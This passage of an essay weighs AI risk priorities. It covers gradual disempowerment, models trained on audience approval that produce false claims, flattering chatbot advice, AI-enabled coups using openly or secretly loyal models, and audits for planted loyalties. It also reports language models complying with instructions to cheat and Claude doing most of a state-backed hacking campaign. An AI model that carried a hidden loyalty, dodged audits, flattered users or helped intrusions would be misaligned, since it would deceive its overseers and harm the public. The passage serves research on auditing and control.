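A regulator who tracked the share of the wholesaler's large orders approved by a human would have seen it fall from all to none. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of this kind. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of gross domestic product as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Their cultural measures include how much widely consumed material AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

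Such numbers are hard to interpret. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone has AI write all their code, they may not have lost anything important. The post suggests supplementing the numbers with interviews and other social science. In the wholesaler's case, the count would have fallen to zero whether or not the buyers had been protecting anyone.

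Kulveit and colleagues also discuss requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost under a rule, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that accepts the loss may fall behind one that doesn't.

They are more hopeful about AI delegates, systems that would represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition that is replacing people. This part of their programme needs something very like hidden-goal detection, though they don't make the connection. A person can't easily check what a faster and better-informed delegate agrees to on their behalf, and a delegate that secretly favoured the other side could be worse than no delegate.

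The last item that "Gradual Disempowerment" lists is "ecosystem alignment", which means learning how to preserve human values and influence in a society of many interacting people, institutions and machines. The paper admits that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like. This fits Duvenaud's remark that research in this field is much harder to start on right away than research on treacherous turns.

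### Models trained to win customers and votes

If competition pushes AI systems towards behaviour that people would not otherwise choose, an experiment should show a small version of the effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote competing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 simulated people, who chose between the versions.

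El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of each version. They tested the models on products, candidates and articles that had not appeared in training, and used GPT-4o to check the output for false product claims, populist rhetoric, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet harmful output became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Another gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the reported figure was at least 78.

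The percentages in the abstract look more alarming than the underlying rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's false product claims rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the second training method. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but in the detailed results the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's. Qwen's own gain in vote share under that training was 2.4 percentage points.

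The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Populism and false product claims rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not confined to the simulation. This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

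Nobody planted a hidden goal in these models, but it is less clear whether training left them with something similar, since a learned habit of embellishing is at least a disposition the developers did not intend. El and Zou did not question the models about this habit or study their internal activity, and did not need to, because comparing a pitch with the product description was enough to expose the false claim. The experiment supports one early step of the argument, that competition makes the output worse. It does not test whether people lose jobs or influence as a result, or whether much larger models would behave the same way in a real market.

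### What users hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users instead. Two of the four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that summarises patterns without showing researchers anyone's messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest.

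The ratings covered a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for displaced moral judgment, and 1 in 6,000 for actions against the user's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

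Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

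Anthropic stresses that users asked for this help and usually accepted it with little resistance. Claude did not push them towards an aim of its own, so an auditor searching for hidden goals would typically have found nothing. A test for flattery would have been more useful, because false beliefs most often arose when a model agreed too much with what the user already thought.

Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably. Approval dropped below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but those who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them stayed satisfied. A company that trains its models on users' immediate approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues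 can't say why, since the kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed.

The study covers one company's consumer product and examines conversations one at a time. It has no comparison group of people who turned to a friend or a search engine instead. Its connection to gradual disempowerment is also indirect, since someone can take bad advice from Claude about a partner without losing their job, savings or vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. On their account, if those teams win and their work reflects distorted values, important work will drift away from what people want.

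### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he writes that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. In the second case, humanity as a whole has not lost control.

He grants that human wages would disappear, but some people would still own capital, and superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which culture to pay for. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

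Davidson then asks how the process could disempower the heads of the leading states and AI companies. They are few, they have strong reasons to keep their power, and if alignment is solved, they will have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them of the danger. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

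He would also leave much of the work for later, because a gradual process gives people time to study the problem and use better AI to solve it. With a coup or an AI takeover, it may be too late to stop it by the time people notice. If he is right, this favours working on hidden goals over gradual disempowerment today.

Kulveit answered in the comments that the dispute depends partly on what "alignment" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. If an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. Davidson replied that even under the first definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks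 power, so they also disagree about the probabilities.

Kulveit also doubted that owning capital would be enough. Property rights depend on a state's willingness to enforce them, and money collected in someone's name is not always theirs to spend. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say over the revenue. He also objected that what people watch and read shapes what they want, so consumers can't act as an independent check on the producers of culture. He said, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence right-wing American discussion and even Elon Musk. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture, which weakens the comparison.

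Duvenaud, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. Another commenter responded that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Duvenaud's better point was that wages are a form of insurance. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

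In his interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compared today's owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. This shows that owning the old economy does not guarantee a share of the new one. But those who got rich from industry were also human, so the example supports Davidson's prediction about concentrated power at least as well as Kulveit's about humanity in general.

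Davidson fared less well in the exchange about states. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its nominal leader, as officials are supposed to now. If they obeyed the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another co-author of the paper suggested that some would see it and not mind, because they could be rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Each leader who accepts this bargain puts pressure on the others to do the same. A different commenter objected to Kulveit's example of kings, because English and French monarchs lost their powers openly, through rebellion and execution.

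Davidson's case depends most on truthful advisers. When he tried to make the strongest argument for the other side, he suggested that companies might know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. The approval ratings on Claude.ai give this some support. Leaders would also need to know whether an adviser was truthful, and testing that is a job for auditors. Hidden-goal detection could therefore help prevent gradual disempowerment, even when hidden goals aren't the cause, by giving leaders grounds to trust a warning.

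Davidson also suggests that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues largely set aside. Well-aligned systems might govern more competently and less selfishly than humans do. Collins, who takes gradual disempowerment seriously, notes that research since 1954 has found that statistical prediction outperforms human judgment in some fields, and he thinks people should take advantage of that. So a fall in the number of human decisions is not always a loss, and Kulveit and colleagues would need measures that separate the harmful cases from the rest.

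### Where the resistance went

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies as well as for them, and he expects their reactions to slow, redirect or reverse the trends.

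Those reactions depend on what people believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social rupture, which he calls a social singularity, before anyone has built such AI.

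The criticism is fair about emphasis but overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that resistance tends to put pressure on one institution by relying on another that AI is also weakening. They lack evidence about how strong the resistance would be, and Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly heuristic, don't supply it either. A conflict over AI might preserve human influence, but it might also lead governments to automate their police sooner.

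### How much of the danger depends on concealment

The concealment share is the fraction of expected catastrophes from one route that would depend on a model hiding a goal, and it is used later to compare research priorities. None of these writers estimates it for gradual disempowerment, so any figure has to be inferred.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users and makers. This implies that the share of loss-of-control risk involving hidden goals is near zero. The central scenario of Kulveit and colleagues implies the same, since every system in it follows its goals. But they designed the scenario to show that hidden goals aren't necessary for a loss of control, not that they would be rare in a real one. Their co-author also worries that people will knowingly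 build AI that seeks power and hand power to it, but this adds nothing to the share because the AI's goal wouldn't be hidden.

Davidson's position is consistent with a much wider range for the share of gradual disempowerment in which a model hides its aims. If the disempowerment of everyone under solved alignment has a weight of 1, then on one reading of his guess, catastrophes from misalignment have a weight of 10, though many of those would be sudden takeovers, which belong to a different route. If 2 of the 10 are gradual and a model hides its aims in half of those, the share is 1 in 3. The share is zero if no model hides its aims, and 10 in 11, or about 91%, if all 10 are gradual and all depend on hiding.

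The version that Davidson considers most distinctive suggests a low share. Its AI systems are somewhat misaligned, but they don't seek power, obstruct oversight or cover their tracks. If a system sabotages alignment research while pretending to be aligned, he counts that as part of the ordinary takeover scenario. Much of the range in estimates therefore comes from classification. Someone who counts slow, concealed takeovers as gradual disempowerment will arrive at a higher share than someone who counts them as misalignment, even if both expect the same events.

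Jedlička's argument could imply that hidden goals matter in a larger share of cases, even though the danger is lower. People mostly resist losses they can see. If their resistance prevents many of the open cases, hidden goals will account for a larger share of those that remain.

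## Power concentration with openly and secretly loyal AI

Davidson worries more about a few people taking power than about everyone losing it. He wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

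"AI-Enabled Coups" names three risk factors. A leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to that leader. A few people could have exclusive access to AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Or someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. Only the secret loyalty is a hidden goal, so the value of auditing for hidden goals depends on which of the three a plotter would use.

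The analysis concerns AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, AI that can outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Openly or secretly loyal AI also becomes dangerous mainly once governments and armies rely on it.

### Why a coup needs so many people

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs some soldiers to take part and others to stay in their barracks, and any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. After seizing power, a ruler still needs police, civil servants and workers, who can resign, leak documents or strike.

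Kulveit and colleagues describe this dependence disappearing slowly, without anyone planning it, whereas in a coup someone deliberately exploits its disappearance. If robots that obey one person replace soldiers, that person no longer has to persuade anybody. The robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. AI could eventually replace even the allies who had helped the new ruler.

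Forethought doesn't expect AI to be this obedient by default, since armies and the public will want it to follow the law. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival power is growing. The head of state argues that the commander-in-chief should be able to command them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

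Military robots designed to obey the head of state would pass an audit for hidden goals, because their designers intended that obedience. Anyone who read the specification could see the problem, and testers could also find it by simulating a constitutional crisis and watching whom the robots obeyed. Forethought wants several independent groups to run such tests before any army deploys autonomous weapons. These groups would be looking for an openly written bad rule, which is easier to find than a concealed one but can be harder to fix if a powerful person wants to keep it.

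### Who refuses to cheat

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that machines refuse less often than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same dishonest instructions. In one task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. They also wrote instructions for an agent to report for them, and some told the agent to cheat. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. In a second task, the agent declared a participant's earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax.

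The rates below are for instructions to cheat as much as possible. They come from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

| Task | People who complied | How often GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

The people who refused did so even though they could lose their bonus. Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which usually complied too. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The experiment is also very different from a coup. The few cents at stake put little pressure on participants, whereas a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. And a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help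 arrest members of parliament.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people refused to follow a dishonest order without being told to refuse, while the models mostly needed an explicit prohibition. Of three warnings, each tested in two positions, a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best. With every other combination, three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll task. In a coup, however, the plotter may be the person who controls the AI's instructions, so a ban helps only if that person can't remove it.

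People also asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. When they reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a simple program, but only about 15% were honest when they could set a dial anywhere between accuracy and profit. A president could likewise tell an AI staff to keep order in the capital and leave it to work out any illegal steps.

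Machines could also be better than people at refusing illegitimate orders. Soldiers decide individually, but all copies of a model have had the same training, so a rule against attacking a parliament could hold across a whole army. However, any gap in the rule would also be in every copy.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

Exclusive access to advanced AI could make a coup possible even in a country whose army uses no AI. A person whose AI was far better than anyone else's at designing and making weapons could build a private force before the government noticed. Strategic advice from a superior AI could help a head of state win elections, exploit gaps in the constitution and remove checks on executive power one at a time. If the army did use autonomous weapons, someone whose AI was superior at hacking might be able to take them over.

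Forethought expects access to the most advanced AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer organisations will be able to afford it, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead. Fewer people within each organisation may also be able to use its best systems. In 2025 many employees had access because they were needed to develop the next systems. If AI takes over that work, a chief executive could cite security to restrict others' access while keeping their own, and nobody else might know how capable the systems were.

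Here an audit has nothing to find for a different reason. The danger comes from only a few people having the model, and an auditor cannot discover that by studying it. The model itself may have no improper loyalty, and could be one that everybody would be glad to have.

The obvious remedy is to share access, but that can put dangerous abilities in the hands of terrorists. Forethought therefore treats each ability differently:

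- Strategic advice should usually be available to the public, or at least to all political parties, auditors and company staff.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems, who could use it to find and repair weaknesses.
- A company's employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can use it to build something the others are unable to check.
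- Few people should have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee its use.

### Rules and several suppliers

Forethought also proposes rules about what AI may do, no matter who gives the order. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around an AI company's security or plant a secret loyalty. Government AI should not serve a party's interests. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could prevent this by passing orders through several officers or requiring several to approve them. Forethought suggests more tentatively that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

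The rule that AI must follow the law gives less protection than it seems to. During a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law is, and the AI would have to choose between them. Many steps towards a coup are individually legal, and some look like ordinary lobbying. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records of how people use their systems and review those records for patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal.

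Governments should also buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's systems would not be enough for a coup. For the same reason, Forethought advises against merging a country's AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. It acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing between companies and make theft harder.

A determined leader might abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards involve other parties, and a government cannot change a supplier's contract by itself. It adds that other plotters may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling protections first. The argument about contracts has since had something like a test.

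### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

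In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

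The dispute over the two limits was about what the Pentagon could openly ask Claude to do, so a perfect audit for hidden goals would not have settled it. A system for watching the whole population could have no hidden goal, obey its operators and, if Anthropic was right about the law, be legal.

On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In March, Anthropic had also asked an appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review another designation, made under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*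 reports the company's argument that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

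Forethought was right that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite the contract alone, but that didn't fully protect the two limits, because the Pentagon could threaten the company and buy from somebody else. Hegseth pointed out in the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Having several suppliers protects a state if one betrays it, but also makes it easier for the state to replace a supplier that tries to restrain it. A restriction written into law would bind every supplier.

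It isn't obvious that a company should have such a veto. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the armed forces can't be sure they can rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Someone worried about concentrated power could add that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Forethought wants contracts to give each side the power to stop especially dangerous projects. This would limit both sides but also make disputes like this one more common.

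Fear of hidden behaviour did come up in court. The government first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery, which turned out to be false. It then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust the company. At the appeals hearing in May, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

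If that worry was sincere, a credible independent audit might have addressed part of it. The district court doubted that it was sincere, partly because the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract after declaring the company a danger. Even so, a government that cannot check what it buys has to trust the seller, and in a future dispute the seller might deserve suspicion.

### When the loyalty has to be secret

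Heads of state already command the army and can openly ask for weapons that obey them. A chief executive would need the weapons to be secretly loyal, because no army would knowingly buy drones that obey their manufacturer. The Forethought report therefore recommends that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, and it calls for research on detecting them that builds on the experiment by Marks and colleagues. In the report's other two routes to a coup, an auditor would have nothing to find.

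The argument for giving audits low priority depended on a model's real aims matching its disclosed ones. A secretly loyal model's aims don't match, so a perfect audit would flag it. A researcher who thinks most of the danger comes from people seizing power might therefore rank hidden-goal detection near the top, even if they think accidental scheming is unlikely.

In Forethought's main scenario, a chief executive has replaced the company's researchers with AI that openly obeys him. He orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty to the next until one reaches the army. In 2025, Forethought judged that making a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Automating the research would remove those people, just as automating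 the army would remove the soldiers. By the time the army inspected the systems it bought, the loyalty might be several generations old. Audits would therefore have to start inside the company, on systems that customers never see.

Forethought doesn't say how likely each route is, so the concealment share for coups has to come from elsewhere. If, for example, four of ten equally likely coups use openly loyal AI, four use exclusive access and two use secret loyalties, the share is 20%. But the routes overlap. If the plotter in one of the exclusive-access coups also depended on a secretly loyal model that hid its abilities from inspectors, the share rises to 30%. A researcher who mainly fears coups by presidents will probably choose a low figure, and one who mainly fears coups by chief executives will probably choose a higher one.

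### Narrow and broad loyalties

Secret loyalties differ in how often they are active and in the range of actions they allow. A loyalty has a narrow trigger if it affects the model only in particular circumstances, and a broad one if the model is always looking for chances to help its beneficiary. Its range of action is narrow if the model does one fixed thing, and broad if the model decides for itself what would help. The examples in the table are invented.

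| | One fixed action | Whatever would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Only in particular circumstances** | A purchasing assistant ranks one supplier first whenever a certain ministry invites bids | A military adviser behaves normally until a succession crisis, then gives whatever advice helps one general |
| **All the time** | A news summariser leaves one politician's scandals out of every summary | An office assistant considers in every task how it could help its maker's chief executive |

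A coup of the kind Forethought describes would need something like the military adviser, which waits for an opportunity and then acts flexibly. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but it is unclear whether current methods can produce the broadest kind. If they can't, the danger for now is closer to corruption or sabotage than to the overthrow of a government.

A model can also pick up a loyalty by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that something like this may have happened when Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering a question. An accidental loyalty isn't a secret loyalty under the definition used here, which requires that someone put it there on purpose. It would still be a problem in a government adviser, and an audit for favouritism could detect it without first establishing who was to blame.

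### Looking for a loyalty that someone planted

A planted loyalty has to benefit someone, and few people or organisations have both a motive and the means to tamper with an important model. The candidates include company executives and employees, governments, and firms that supply the developer. An auditor can check whether the model favours each candidate in turn. This is easier than checking whether it has any hidden goal at all, because an accidental goal could be almost anything, including something no human has ever wanted.

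Testing a list of names also creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 candidates, and each test has a 1% chance of falsely reporting favouritism, a model that favours none of them will produce two false alarms on average. Models also treat famous people differently simply because the training data contains more about them. The auditor therefore has to compare each candidate with similar people, such as one company's chief executive with the heads of its rivals, and needs further evidence before accusing anybody.

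Some of that evidence may lie outside the model. A person who tampers with training may leave traces in the data, the code or the records of who had access to them. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, investigators identified the planted goal after finding the training data behind it. Goals that arise by accident leave no record of tampering. But records are useful only if the company keeps them and the culprit can't alter them.

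Audits can also deter people from planting loyalties, because people can fear punishment. Suppose a plotter would gain *G* if a planted loyalty went unnoticed and lose *L* if an audit exposed it, and the audit would expose it with probability *p*. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so an audit deters anyone for whom *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the plotter would lose four times as much from exposure as they would gain from success, an audit that catches more than one loyalty in five is enough to deter them. The same audit might miss almost four in five accidental goals, and it would not make those goals rarer, because a training process cannot fear punishment.

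This works better against an employee who wants to enrich himself than against someone who expects to rule a country, for whom *G* may be enormous. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* guesses that many plotters would accept a 90% risk of AI taking over for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. A plotter who expects to control the courts afterwards is also unlikely to worry about punishment.

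The auditor's biggest disadvantage is that a plotter can learn how audits work and prepare for them. Nobody does this when a goal arises by accident in ordinary training, so a method's good results on accidental goals may overstate how well it would do against an intelligent opponent. Auditors could keep some tests private, but outside researchers would then find it harder to judge whether those tests work.

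The plotter may also be the person who commissions the audit. A company that fears accidental scheming has good reason to help its auditors, since its own staff could be among the victims, but a chief executive who has ordered a secret loyalty wants them to fail. Forethought therefore prefers independent auditors with full access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code and its history. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests giving the company's own team full access and outsiders less, which works only if that team is independent of the people it may have to accuse.

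A plotter has to get the intended goal into the model, a difficulty that accidental scheming does not involve. If researchers still don't know how to give a model a chosen goal reliably, the plotter may hand power to a system with a different goal, and both the plotter and the public would lose. Finnveden concludes that preventing secret loyalties could also make an AI takeover less likely, because fewer plotters would hand power to AI systems that might act against them.

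### The detection work this favours

Controlling the training pipeline (the data, code and computers that produce a model) matters much more if the threat is a planted loyalty. Forethought recommends dividing the work among several teams, having more than one person review all the code, and restricting who can change the data or the finished model. Developers can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters right after training and store copies in several places. If anyone alters the model later, the fingerprint will no longer match. These controls have to bind senior executives too, which is probably the hardest part because executives can usually overrule the people who run security.

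Strict control of the pipeline would not prevent a goal from arising by accident in training that everyone approved. A researcher can therefore support such control without thinking that accidental scheming is common. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, which also helps prevent theft of the model.

Tests for named beneficiaries also deserve more attention than they would if accidental goals were the only concern. An auditor could give a model the same request on behalf of a possible beneficiary and several comparable people, then check whether it works harder, breaks more rules or gives more favourable advice for the possible beneficiary. Auditors can also investigate how a loyal model recognises whom it serves, since it needs some way to do so.

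In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs mostly missed narrow loyalties. This strengthens the case for giving auditors access to training data and internals, but it does not show that auditors with that access would succeed. In AuditBench, tools that examined internals helped little on the hardest models to audit. Looking for unusual treatment of one named person is a more precise task than the tools had in AuditBench, but a model's ordinary knowledge of a famous person may be hard to distinguish from loyalty.

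Much of the work on detecting hidden goals in general also applies to secret loyalties. Both kinds of audit need interpretability tools, practiced investigators, and models with a known hidden goal to measure success on. Researchers can build more of these test models and publish how often auditors found the hidden goal without publishing how they made the models. They also need to find out which existing methods work on loyalties, and whether a loyalty can be removed without knowing what triggers it. Progress on these tasks would also help against accidental goals, so a funder doesn't have to decide which threat is larger before funding them.

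Auditors will increasingly use AI to inspect AI, and a plotter who controlled the training of one system might also control the one inspecting it. Better auditing methods alone won't solve this problem. Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers helps, because independently developed systems can be used to check one another. Using several suppliers also limits the damage from a loyalty that nobody finds, as would a simple off-switch that works without the model's cooperation. But if one company is far ahead, its rivals' systems may be too weak to inspect its models, and armies will be tempted to buy only from the leader.

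## Malicious use and the defences that come first

Making a model secretly loyal requires tampering with its training, but most people who misuse AI need only an account or a download, because an ordinary model will already do much of what they ask. The argument for giving hidden-goal detection low priority should therefore be strongest for misuse.

### One campaign, link by link

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into organisations' computers. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them.

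The campaign depended on people who wanted to break in, a model that could help them, safeguards that failed to stop them, and vulnerable targets. Removing any one of these would have stopped the campaign or made it harder.

| What an attacker needs | Work that can take it away |
|---|---|
| A reason to attack | Policing, sanctions and diplomacy |
| A model capable of helping | Tests of dangerous capabilities, identity and access checks, removal of hazardous knowledge |
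| Safeguards that fail or don't exist | Misuse filters, monitoring of accounts, tamper-resistant open-weight models |
| A vulnerable target | Patching, automatic containment of intrusions, public-health defences |

Although Claude did most of the work, the harmful goal came from the operators. They were Claude's users, and they had every reason to hide what they were doing from Anthropic. If an auditor had proved that Claude had no hidden goal, nothing in the table would have changed.

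### The work that breaks a link

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do when someone asks it to, so that its developer knows how carefully to guard it. Two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test that UK AISI has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advises organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates faster. That advice would be the same whether or not either model had aims of its own.

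A misuse filter checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. But a harmless-looking request can have a harmful purpose, as Narayanan and Kapoor found with phishing, so companies also watch what an account does over time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who study threats at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts and concluded that an attacker's technical skill is a poorer guide to the danger they pose than security experts have assumed. That makes sense if a model can supply the skill. But Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out, and the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring.

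Identity and access checks let a company offer the same model on different terms. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. The versions differ in what they will help with and who may use them, but an audit for hidden goals would probably give the same result for both, since they share whatever aims the model has.

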